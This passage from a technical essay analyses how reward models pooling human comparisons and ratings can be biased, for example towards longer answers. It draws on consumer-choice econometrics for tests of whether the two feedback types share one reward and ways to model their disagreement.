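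A pooled model can end up favoring whichever type of feedback was easier to collect. A designer who gathers three ratings for every comparison, because ratings are quick, may unintentionally make the model favor ratings.

The fitting process can also reinforce an early lead. A mode that fits slightly better gets a lower noise level and therefore more weight, which makes it fit better still. In Kirchdorfer and colleagues' image network, the weights did recover from a different starting point, but this took about 100 rounds of training, a quarter of the total. When there are two solutions, as with the conflicting pair, a program that starts near the worse one may stay there.

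The reward model's flexibility also matters. A network that can memorise single ratings on a continuous scale pushes σ towards 0, which produces the unbounded likelihood described earlier, and the ratings then outweigh the comparisons, however many there are. Too little flexibility can also distort the result. Suppose people's ratings depend on the length of an answer and their choices depend on its accuracy, and the reward model can measure length but can't check facts. It will predict the ratings well but not the choices, so the fit will treat the choices as random, with β near 0, and the model will learn to reward length. The choices are discounted because the model can't detect accuracy, which is what the designer most needs it to learn.

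### Ratings that reward length

A model that can measure both accuracy and length still learns the wrong reward if the errors in either choices or ratings depend on one of those features. Suppose the designer wants to reward only accuracy, and accuracy and length are unrelated across the answers. People choose the more accurate of two answers regardless of length, but their ratings rise by one point for each unit of accuracy and one point for each unit of length.

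The model learns a weight for each feature. Choices and ratings both imply a weight of 1 for accuracy. For length, choices imply a weight of 0 and ratings imply 1. If they are equally informative about length, the pooled estimate is about 0.5. If 100 choices and 100 ratings give a standard error of 0.07, then 10,000 of each give 0.007, but the estimate is still about 0.5. More data average out the random error in the ratings, but not the error that recurs in the rating of every long answer.

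An answer that is one unit less accurate and three units longer scores half a point higher under the learned reward. A chatbot trained on this reward would learn to pad its answers, since adding words is easier than getting facts right.

Fitting σ helps only a little. The ratings now miss the model's predictions by an amount that depends on length, so σ rises from 1 to about 1.15. With β held fixed, the weight on length falls from 0.5 to about 0.43. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023) describes the general problem, in which a wrong model of one data source can corrupt inferences about a parameter it shares with another source.

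The evidence that people's ratings favour length is weak. In Bansal and colleagues' human data, scores did not rise with answer length, and chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. Their abstract says that annotators rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when comparing answers. In the "peeling" example, however, the raters marked the denser answer down, so the direction of any such bias in people remains unclear.

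The evidence for AI judges is better, and it supports the opposite conclusion. Tripathi and colleagues found that features such as wordiness sway comparisons far more than scores. They also built pairs of answers that both followed every instruction and differed only in style. Depending on the judge, the scores tied for 85% to 93% of these pairs, but the comparisons tied for only 2% to 7%.

A pooled model gives more weight to the more consistent mode, so it could easily favour the biased one. Comparisons that consistently favour the same style are highly predictable, so they get a large β and a large weight. The scores correctly treat the two answers as equal, but once the model has learned to reward the style, it treats those scores as insensitive to reward.

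### Noise that differs from pair to pair

The remaining premise is that one number can describe the noise in a whole feedback mode. *Pair Difficulty Matters* reports that AI judges are less consistent on close pairs, which is compatible with this premise because the Bradley-Terry rule predicts it with a constant β. The premise fails when two pairs have the same reward gap but people are much more reliable on one of them.

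Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, explains how this can happen. People have limited time and attention, and some differences are harder to notice than others. One answer may have an obvious formatting mistake, while another contains a false claim that takes twenty minutes to check. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one item over another are

η + β · (difference in reward)

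where β depends on the pair and measures how much attention the difference gets. The term η covers any default tendency, such as picking the first answer or the more confident one. "Reward" here means the value a person would assign after careful thought.

If people split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may be much worse in a way that few people notice. A standard model scores them as equally good either way. This matters most when an answer looks fine but has a serious hidden flaw.

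Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking when most people get every pair right. In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. B's advantage over C is easy to see, but A's advantage over either of the others is not. With one of the noise levels that Xing considers, the results are:

| Pair | True reward gap | Observed wins for the better item | Wins predicted by the Bradley-Terry fit |
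|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted rewards are 0.99 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model ranks B first. B beats C by a wide margin and A beats C by a narrow one. With a constant β, the model can fit these margins only by giving B a higher reward than A, and this outweighs the direct evidence that A beats B. The percentages are exact long-run frequencies, so collecting more comparisons in the same way would not correct the ranking.

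In a pooled model, accurate ratings could restore the right order only if they had enough weight to overcome the comparisons. A single β for all comparisons can't reduce the weight of the misleading ones alone, because lowering it also reduces the weight of the comparison of A with B.

Giving each pair its own β would not solve the problem either. Xing proves that any set of rewards can fit the comparisons perfectly if β and η can vary freely by pair. Even with every η at 0, any rewards that agree with the majority on each pair will fit. The data then determine the order of the items that people compared, but not the size of the gaps between their rewards.

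Low attention increases the number of comparisons needed even when β is known. If the rewards of two items differ by 1, identifying the better one with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 comparisons at β = 1 and at least 324 at β = 0.1, whatever the method of analysis.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two chatbots. If one reward per chatbot explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop of chatbots would cancel out, apart from sampling error. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs, the part that did not cancel made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Sampling error alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

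This is decent evidence against a single reward per chatbot, but weak evidence about attention. The votes combine many people and many kinds of question, which Xing notes could create the same pattern. For example, one chatbot may be better at poems and another at code. The excess was largest for coding questions, as the attention account predicts, but there was none for mathematics, where answers also take effort to check. The excess also shrank when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The misfit is small, roughly a thousandth of a bit per vote, so one reward per chatbot is probably good enough for ranking chatbots overall.

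A perception experiment gives a clearer measurement of how much β can vary within a mode. In data that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap was known. The fitted β ranged from 0.45 for the least reliable person to 2.70 for the most reliable. If different people judge different pairs, as they usually do in chatbot datasets, β also varies between pairs.

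Some recent methods let the noise vary within a mode. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) learns from two sets of demonstrations, one given at the start and one after the robot has asked about particular features. People attend to different things in the two sets, so the method assumes the same reward for both but gives each its own rationality values. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β depend on the individual response. Both methods need separate information about where people are unreliable, because the choices alone don't provide it.

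### When discounting a mode still helps

Defenders of separate noise parameters can still argue that these are better than the alternative, because giving a biased mode a large noise level reduces its effect on the learned reward. Ghosal and colleagues' simulations support this for some biases, since fitting β led to better behaviour even though the model of the person was wrong.

For the pair with estimates of +1 and −1, the argument works if the model discounts the right mode:

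| Weighting | Estimate | Error if the choices are right | Error if the ratings are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weights from the standard errors | −0.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Ratings' noise absorbs the conflict | +0.98 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Choices' noise absorbs the conflict | −1 | 2.0 | 0 |

Giving less weight to the biased type of feedback almost eliminates the error, while giving less weight to the other type doubles it compared with equal weights. Fitting by likelihood gives more weight to whichever type has more data or is easier for the model to predict. Separate noise parameters therefore protect against the bias when that type is also the unbiased one, and the designer needs some reason outside the fit to think it is.

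A small bias may not need discounting. *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that if the model of one source is only slightly wrong, pooling adds a moderate bias and can greatly reduce the random error. For two estimates of a single number, pooling with weights from the standard errors beats using the unbiased mode alone exactly when the other mode's bias is smaller than the standard error of the difference between the estimates. In the example, the bias would be 2, well above this limit of 0.22.

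The limit on the bias shrinks as data accumulate. It would be 0.022 with a hundred times the data and 2.2 with a hundredth of the data, in which case pooling would beat the choices alone even with a bias of 2. With enough data, any nonzero fixed bias makes pooling the worse option, contrary to the original argument.

Simulations in *Turning the information-sharing dial* (2022) show how quickly the balance can change. When two datasets had the same underlying coefficients, pooling them cut the average squared error to less than a sixth of the error from one dataset alone. When one of the coefficients differed by 1, pooling made the error 16 times as large, and when it differed by 2, 48 times. (The paper's own method adjusts how much the datasets share, and it avoided most of this damage.)

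Treating bias as noise is easiest to defend when the biases vary from item to item without any pattern. Suppose each item's rating has a stable shift, unrelated to the item's features or to other items' shifts, plus random error, and that each has a standard deviation of 1 across items. If an item has only one rating, the shift and the error have the same effect, so a model that counts both as noise, with a total variance of 2, weights the rating correctly.

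But this stops working when items have many ratings. With 25 ratings of an item, the random error mostly averages out but the shift does not, so the true variance of the average is 1.04. The model assumes that all the noise averages out, so it uses a variance of 2/25, or 0.08, and gives the average rating 13 times too much weight. An analyst can use repeated ratings to look for a stable disagreement, but a pooled model without a separate term for the shift just gives the average more weight as ratings are added.

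## Testing for a common reward and adding mode-specific terms

A separate term for the shift is worth adding only if the modes differ by more than noise. Transport and marketing researchers have worked on this problem since around 1990, when they began to pool data on what people did (revealed preferences) with survey data on what people said they would do (stated preferences). Real trips and purchases have consequences that hypothetical choices lack, but the options people faced may vary too little to show what mattered to them. Surveys can vary one feature at a time.

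### Shared weights and a free scale

In these models, an option's utility (the economists' counterpart of reward) is a weighted sum of its features, such as cost and travel time. Bradley and Daly set out the usual estimator in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis* (1992). The two sources share the same weights but can have different amounts of random error. The estimator multiplies every utility in the second source by a scale factor θ, the spread of the errors in the first source divided by the spread in the second. It then finds the weights and the θ that make both sets of answers most probable. In reward learning, the ratio of two β's corresponds to θ.

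Suppose real trips give weights of −0.4 per dollar and −0.04 per minute, and survey answers give −0.8 and −0.08. The survey weights are twice as large, but a dollar matters as much as ten minutes in both sources, so one set of preferences fits both with θ = 2. If the survey weights were −0.8 and −0.04, a dollar would matter as much as twenty minutes in the survey, and no θ could reconcile the two sources.

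Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, warned that researchers often overlooked the link between the size of the weights and the amount of error. Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, suggest plotting one source's weights against the other's as a quick check. If only the noise differs, the points lie near a straight line through the origin.

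### The Swait-Louviere test

The formal test compares how well different models fit. With K features in common, it goes as follows:

1. Fit each source separately and add the two log-likelihoods. This uses 2K weights.
2. Fit both sources together with one set of weights and a free relative scale. This uses K + 1 numbers.
3. Double the drop in log-likelihood from the first fit to the second. If the sources share preferences, this statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 2K − (K + 1) = K − 1 degrees of freedom. A value too large for that distribution is evidence against shared preferences.
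4. If the shared weights survive, fit both sources again with the relative scale fixed at 1. This removes one more number, so the doubled drop has one degree of freedom. A large value means that the noise levels differ.

The last step has to wait because, if the two sets of weights are not proportional, θ is only a compromise between them that depends on which features the model includes.

The same count works for comparisons and ratings of the same items. The rating model also has an offset and a σ, or a set of cutpoints, but these appear in both the separate and pooled fits, so they cancel. If each of N items has its own free reward instead of a weighted sum, comparisons and ratings each determine N − 1 reward gaps. The pooled model has N − 1 gaps and one relative scale, which leaves N − 2 degrees of freedom. The analyst should require the relative scale to be positive, since otherwise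 ratings that reversed every choice would fit perfectly.

In the earlier example, the weights on accuracy and length are 1 and 0 for choices, and 1 and 1 for ratings, so the test has one degree of freedom. If every weight has a standard error of 0.1, the statistic is about 38, well above the usual cutoff of 3.84. If the standard errors are 0.5, the statistic is about 1.5, even though the weights are the same. Failing to reject a common reward is therefore weak evidence for one, unless the data were precise enough to detect a difference that matters.

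### What the tests have found

By 1999, Hensher and colleagues counted more than a dozen tests for a common reward, with few serious rejections. They argued that anyone who thinks preferences differ between sources should first show that unequal noise can't explain the difference. In one of their examples, Takayuki Morikawa pooled real choices between rail and car with graded comparisons from a survey. The weights from the two sources were proportional, with the survey's scale at 0.27 of the real choices' scale. Because scale is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the error, the survey's error variance was about 14 times as large, not about four times as Hensher and colleagues concluded.

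Most of these tests compared one kind of choice with another, so they provide little evidence about ratings. Studies that compared a wider range of methods had mixed results. *Alternative non-market value-elicitation methods* compared seven ways of valuing the same good, one of which was an actual purchase, using a separate group for each. When each method had its own noise level, the data were consistent with shared preferences for at least four of the seven. Boyle, Holmes and colleagues (2001), in *A Comparison of Conjoint Analysis Response Formats*, could not establish that ratings, rankings and choices agreed, even after converting the ratings to the other formats.

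The result of a consistency test can also depend on the model. Earlier researchers had found consistent preferences in data on Canadian moose hunters. Von Haefen and Phaneuf (2008) reanalysed the data in *Identifying demand parameters in the presence of unobservables*, using a model that allowed hunters' tastes to differ, and rejected consistency.

Bradley and Daly found disagreement within a single ranking task. About 300 bus commuters ranked nine versions of a bus service, and the researchers treated each position as a separate source. Lower positions were noisier, and giving each position its own scale raised the log-likelihood by 88. Giving each position its own weights raised it by another 175, far more than chance would explain. As people went down the list, they seemed to weigh the features differently as well as become more careless.

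### Ratings and choices of yoghurt

The closest case to a pooled reward model is in *Combining and Comparing Consumers' Stated Preference Ratings and Choice Responses* (Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest, 2000). The researchers asked 909 regular yoghurt eaters in the Netherlands to imagine buying a yoghurt with lunch. Each person rated eight yoghurts by giving the probability, from 0 to 100, of buying each one, and then made eight choices, each time picking one of two yoghurts or neither.

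The shared model gave each person one set of weights for both tasks, with cutpoints for the ratings and a free noise level. A more general model let the average weights, and how much they varied between people, differ between ratings and choices. The log-likelihood was −20,607.4 for the shared model, which has 27 parameters, and −20,530.6 for the general one, which has 42. Twice the difference is 153.6, above the cutoff of 25 for a likelihood-ratio test with 15 degrees of freedom, so Conlon and colleagues rejected shared preferences.

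Dividing each average weight by the weight on price removes the units. The table shows the price difference, in guilders, that would offset each improvement:

| Improvement | From choices | From ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% fat instead of 3.5% | 1.02 | 0.71 |
| No artificial flavouring | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 10% fruit instead of 5% | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Recyclable container | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Creamy taste | 0.36 | 0.38 |
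| Biological cultures | 0.30 | 0.34 |

These averages imply a preference reversal between a low-fat yoghurt and a high-fat one that has biological cultures and a recyclable container, with everything else equal. In choices, low fat is worth 1.02 guilders and the other two features together are worth about 0.7, so the low-fat yoghurt is preferred. In ratings, low fat is worth 0.71 guilders and the other two features together are worth 0.84, so the high-fat yoghurt is preferred.

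The two modes still had a lot in common. A model that treated each person's ratings and choices as unrelated had a log-likelihood of −20,864.8, far lower than the shared model's. The shared model also predicted new choices well. For choice sets like the original ones, its predicted shares were off by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the general model and 9.2 for a model fitted to choices alone. With larger choice sets, the three models were almost equally accurate.

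Average shares can understate the harm from the disagreement, because errors on different people and products can cancel out. A small error in one weight matters much more when a system is trained to maximise the reward, because training steers the system towards items that the reward overvalues.

The study also can't show that the mode itself caused the disagreement. Everyone rated before choosing, so practice or fatigue may have contributed. Participants rated the chance of buying rather than quality. The model used the same cutpoints for everyone, so differences in how people used the scale could explain some of the misfit.

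### Several answers from one person

Conlon and colleagues accounted for the correlation between answers from the same person. Many earlier studies did not, because they estimated the relative scale with software built for nested logit, a model of choices among grouped options. For example, bus and train might be grouped as public transport, separate from car. Each group has a parameter that normally describes how similar its options are. Researchers put real choices in one group and survey choices in another, and used this parameter as the relative scale.

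Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007), in *Combining RP and SP data*, object that the nested-logit "trick" assumes all the answers are independent, even when one commuter provides several survey choices and a real trip. They fitted Australian commuting data with the nested-logit method and then with a model that gave each person their own tastes. With the second model, the log-likelihood rose from −2,668.1 to −2,324.7, the estimated value of an hour saved in a car rose from $3.81 to $7.87, and the value of an hour saved on public transport fell from $5.85 to $4.77. These changes show how much the estimates can depend on the model, but they don't isolate the effect of the independence assumption because the two models differed in several ways.

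The choice of model can determine which data source dominates the pooled estimate. Whitehead and Lew (2016) studied 204 Alaskan anglers in *Estimating Recreation Benefits through Joint Estimation of Revealed and Stated Preference*. The nested-logit method gave pooled weights close to those from real fishing trips, but a model that allowed for repeated answers gave weights on the fish caught that were closer to those from the survey.

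Treating repeated answers from the same person as independent also makes a test for a common reward reject too often. Suppose each person gives 16 answers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of an average is then 2.5 times what it would be if the errors were independent. A test statistic of 15 with seven degrees of freedom looks significant (p = 0.04), but dividing it by 2.5 gives 6, which is not significant (p = 0.54). A simple remedy for reward data is to resample whole annotators instead of single answers, refit the models each time and measure how much the difference between the modes varies.

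### Checks for neural reward models

A neural reward model can have millions of parameters, and training usually stops before the likelihood reaches its maximum, so the parameter count does not give usable degrees of freedom for the formal test. Checking how well the model predicts held-out answers can replace that test.

The first check is cross-mode prediction. The analyst trains one network on comparisons and another on ratings of the same items, then uses each to predict held-out answers in both modes. Before scoring the predictions, the analyst refits only β for comparisons and only the response mapping for ratings, to remove differences in units. If the rating network predicts comparisons poorly, the ratings may just be noisier. A result where each network predicts best in the mode it was trained on, as with Bansal and colleagues' two reward models, is stronger evidence that the modes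 disagree.

A closer equivalent of the Swait-Louviere test compares a pooled network with one that has shared layers but a separate reward output for each mode. If the modes share a reward, the pooled network should predict held-out answers at least as well as the other network, because it learns its single output from all the data. If the network with separate outputs predicts clearly better, the modes probably have different rewards.

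Residuals, the differences between people's actual responses and the model's predictions, can show where the rewards behind ratings and comparisons differ. In the example with accuracy and length, the pooled weight on length is about 0.5. Ratings then exceed the predictions by half a point for each extra unit of length. When two answers are equally accurate and one is a unit longer, the model predicts that the longer one will win 62% of the time, but it wins only 50% of the time. A plot of the residuals against length would slope upwards for ratings and downwards for comparisons.

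These residuals should come from held-out answers about the same items. In the training data, a freely fitted reward balances an item's ratings against its comparisons, so chance errors alone can push the two sets of residuals in opposite directions. Chance errors don't do this in held-out answers. There, an item's ratings and comparisons will both tend to be better than predicted if the model has merely underestimated the item, whereas the residuals will point in opposite directions if the modes disagree.

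The analyst can also compare the noise in repeated answers with the noise in the pooled fit. In an earlier example, a stable shift in the ratings raised the pooled σ to 2.24, although repeated ratings would have had a standard deviation of only 1. A network too simple to predict the ratings could raise σ by the same amount. To distinguish these two causes, the analyst can train the same network on ratings alone. If σ falls to about 1, the network can represent the ratings, and σ was higher in the pooled fit because the ratings were combined with the comparisons. If σ stays near 2.24, the network is the more likely cause.

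For comparisons, the equivalent check is how often people repeat their choices. If a pooled model gives the favoured item a 60% chance of winning, two choices by the same person between the same two items should match 52% of the time. A much higher match rate means people are more consistent than the fitted β implies. Differences in taste between people can also raise the match rate, so the check works best when the same people both rate and compare.

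Bradley and Daly worried that their method might have created the differences they found between ranks, so they simulated rankings with equal noise throughout. When they analysed these rankings in the same way, the differences disappeared. An analyst can guard against similar false alarms in a reward model by simulating answers from the pooled fit and running every check on them.

### Adding a term for each mode

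If the checks do reveal a stable disagreement, the model can give each mode its own reward:

r_mode(x) = r(x) + d_mode(x)

Here r(x) is the reward the designer wants to learn for item x, and d_mode(x) is a mode-specific term, which is added to the modelled reward for only one feedback mode. Comparisons depend on r + d_comparison, and ratings depend on r + d_rating. Each mode still has its own noise parameter, but this parameter no longer has to account for disagreement between the modes.

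The data can't determine all three functions. Choose any function h(x), add it to r, and subtract it from both mode-specific terms:

r + d_comparison = (r + h) + (d_comparison − h)

r + d_rating = (r + h) + (d_rating − h)

The reward in each mode is the same as before, so every answer keeps its probability. The difference d_rating − d_comparison is also unchanged, because h cancels, and it is the most the analyst can learn about the two terms from the data. In the length example, the analyst can learn that ratings give length one unit more weight than choices do. But even with more ratings and comparisons, the analyst cannot determine whether ratings overvalue length by one unit, choices undervalue it by one unit, or each is off by half a unit.

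Measuring the difference between the rewards in the two modes requires a common unit, and comparisons don't determine the difference's zero point. Conlon and colleagues report that price had about 20% more effect in ratings than in choices, but they had to fix the units of the ratings by convention. Price mattered 44% more in ratings when measured against the weight on fat, but 19% less when measured against the weight on recyclable packaging. A designer therefore has to assume that something, such as the value of accuracy, is the same in both modes before measuring how much the weight on length differs.

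Adding a penalty or a prior makes the program return a single answer, but the assumption then determines how the program divides the difference. Suppose the difference for some item is δ, and the prior gives the two terms independent normal distributions with mean zero and variances v_comparison and v_rating. If the data provide no other information about r, the best estimate is

d_rating = δ · v_rating / (v_rating + v_comparison)

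If the two variances are equal, half of the difference δ is attributed to comparisons and half to ratings. Setting v_comparison to zero attributes all of it to ratings. More data make the estimate of δ more precise but don't change how it is split. A designer who adds an extra output for ratings but not for comparisons is therefore trusting comparisons, perhaps without realizing it.

A more specific theory of the bias is easier to test. In *Ask a Hypothetical Question, Get a Valuable Answer?*, Azevedo, Herriges and Kling (2000) compared the number of trips 278 households took to Iowa wetlands with the number they said they would have taken at a higher cost per trip. Critics of surveys suspect that people ignore their budgets when answering, while critics of travel data suspect that researchers measure the cost of trips badly. Azevedo and colleagues fitted one model for each theory, the first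 letting only the effect of income differ between the two sources and the second letting only the effect of cost differ. Neither fitted noticeably better than a fully shared model, and both fitted much worse than a model in which all the weights could differ.

Among the 2025 and 2026 methods, MAVRL, SCoRa, and Goldberger and Rudi's method assume that both mode-specific terms are zero. Metz and colleagues train separate reward models, which can differ in any way, and then average them. The default tendency η in Xing's model is the closest to a mode-specific term, but the model covers only comparisons.

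### Deciding which mode to trust

In the wetlands study, allowing separate noise levels for actual trips and survey answers barely improved the fit, because the two sources were about equally noisy. Allowing separate weights raised the log-likelihood from −1,127.5 to −1,114.4, a clear rejection of shared preferences. The estimated benefit of the visits was about $100 from actual trips, $265 from the survey and $204 from the pooled model, and the rejection does little to settle which to use.

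Azevedo and colleagues describe three responses to the result. People who trust observed behaviour will see it as evidence against surveys. People who trust surveys can see it as evidence that researchers measured travel costs badly. Others will use the pooled estimate anyway, because they expect each source to correct the other's faults. Azevedo and colleagues add in a footnote that researchers could also present the two separate estimates as bounds on the true value.

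A designer with conflicting ratings and comparisons has the same options. Suppose a chatbot could make an answer one unit less accurate and three units longer. The table shows how much its reward would change in the length example:

| Assumption | Weight on length | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Choices are right | 0 | −1 |
| Ratings are right | 1 | +2 |
| The average is right | 0.5 | +0.5 |
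| Either could be right | 0 to 1 | −1 to +2 |

Trusting choices would train the chatbot not to make this change. Conlon and colleagues lean towards choices because people may exaggerate their ratings to influence a manufacturer, for example by sounding keen on new features so that more products appear. Their results partly fit this explanation, but they did not test people's motives, and annotators judging a chatbot have less reason to exaggerate. Loomes and Pogrebna used choices as a baseline without claiming that choices reveal true preference.

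Trusting ratings would train the chatbot to make the change. That would be right if longer answers were more useful in ways that people overlook when comparing. Ratings may also be the safer reference when the feedback comes from AI judges, since Tripathi and colleagues found that distracting features influenced judges' comparisons much more than their scores. The better reference may vary by feature. For example, comparisons might be more reliable for accuracy and ratings for style.

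Averaging makes sense if the designer has reason to think the two modes err by similar amounts in opposite directions. If one mode is unbiased, the average keeps half of the other's bias, and in this example that is enough to give the less accurate answer the higher reward.

Outside evidence can sometimes justify trusting one mode over the other. Experts could check the facts in a sample of answers, and the designer could then see which mode tracks accuracy better and which favors longer answers when accuracy is equal. This works only if the designer has already decided that length has no value of its own. A third kind of feedback could also help if it doesn't share the biases of the other two.

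Without such evidence, the designer can keep both rewards. One way is to measure each answer's gain over the same reference answer under both rewards, in a common unit, and train the chatbot on the smaller gain. The longer, less accurate answer would then score −1, while an answer that was one unit more accurate without being longer would score +1. The system could also ask a person whenever the two rewards favour different actions, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest for the assistant booking a flight. But questions take people's time, and training on the smaller gain would make the chatbot too brief if users did want longer answers. Neither approach protects against a bias that ratings and comparisons share.
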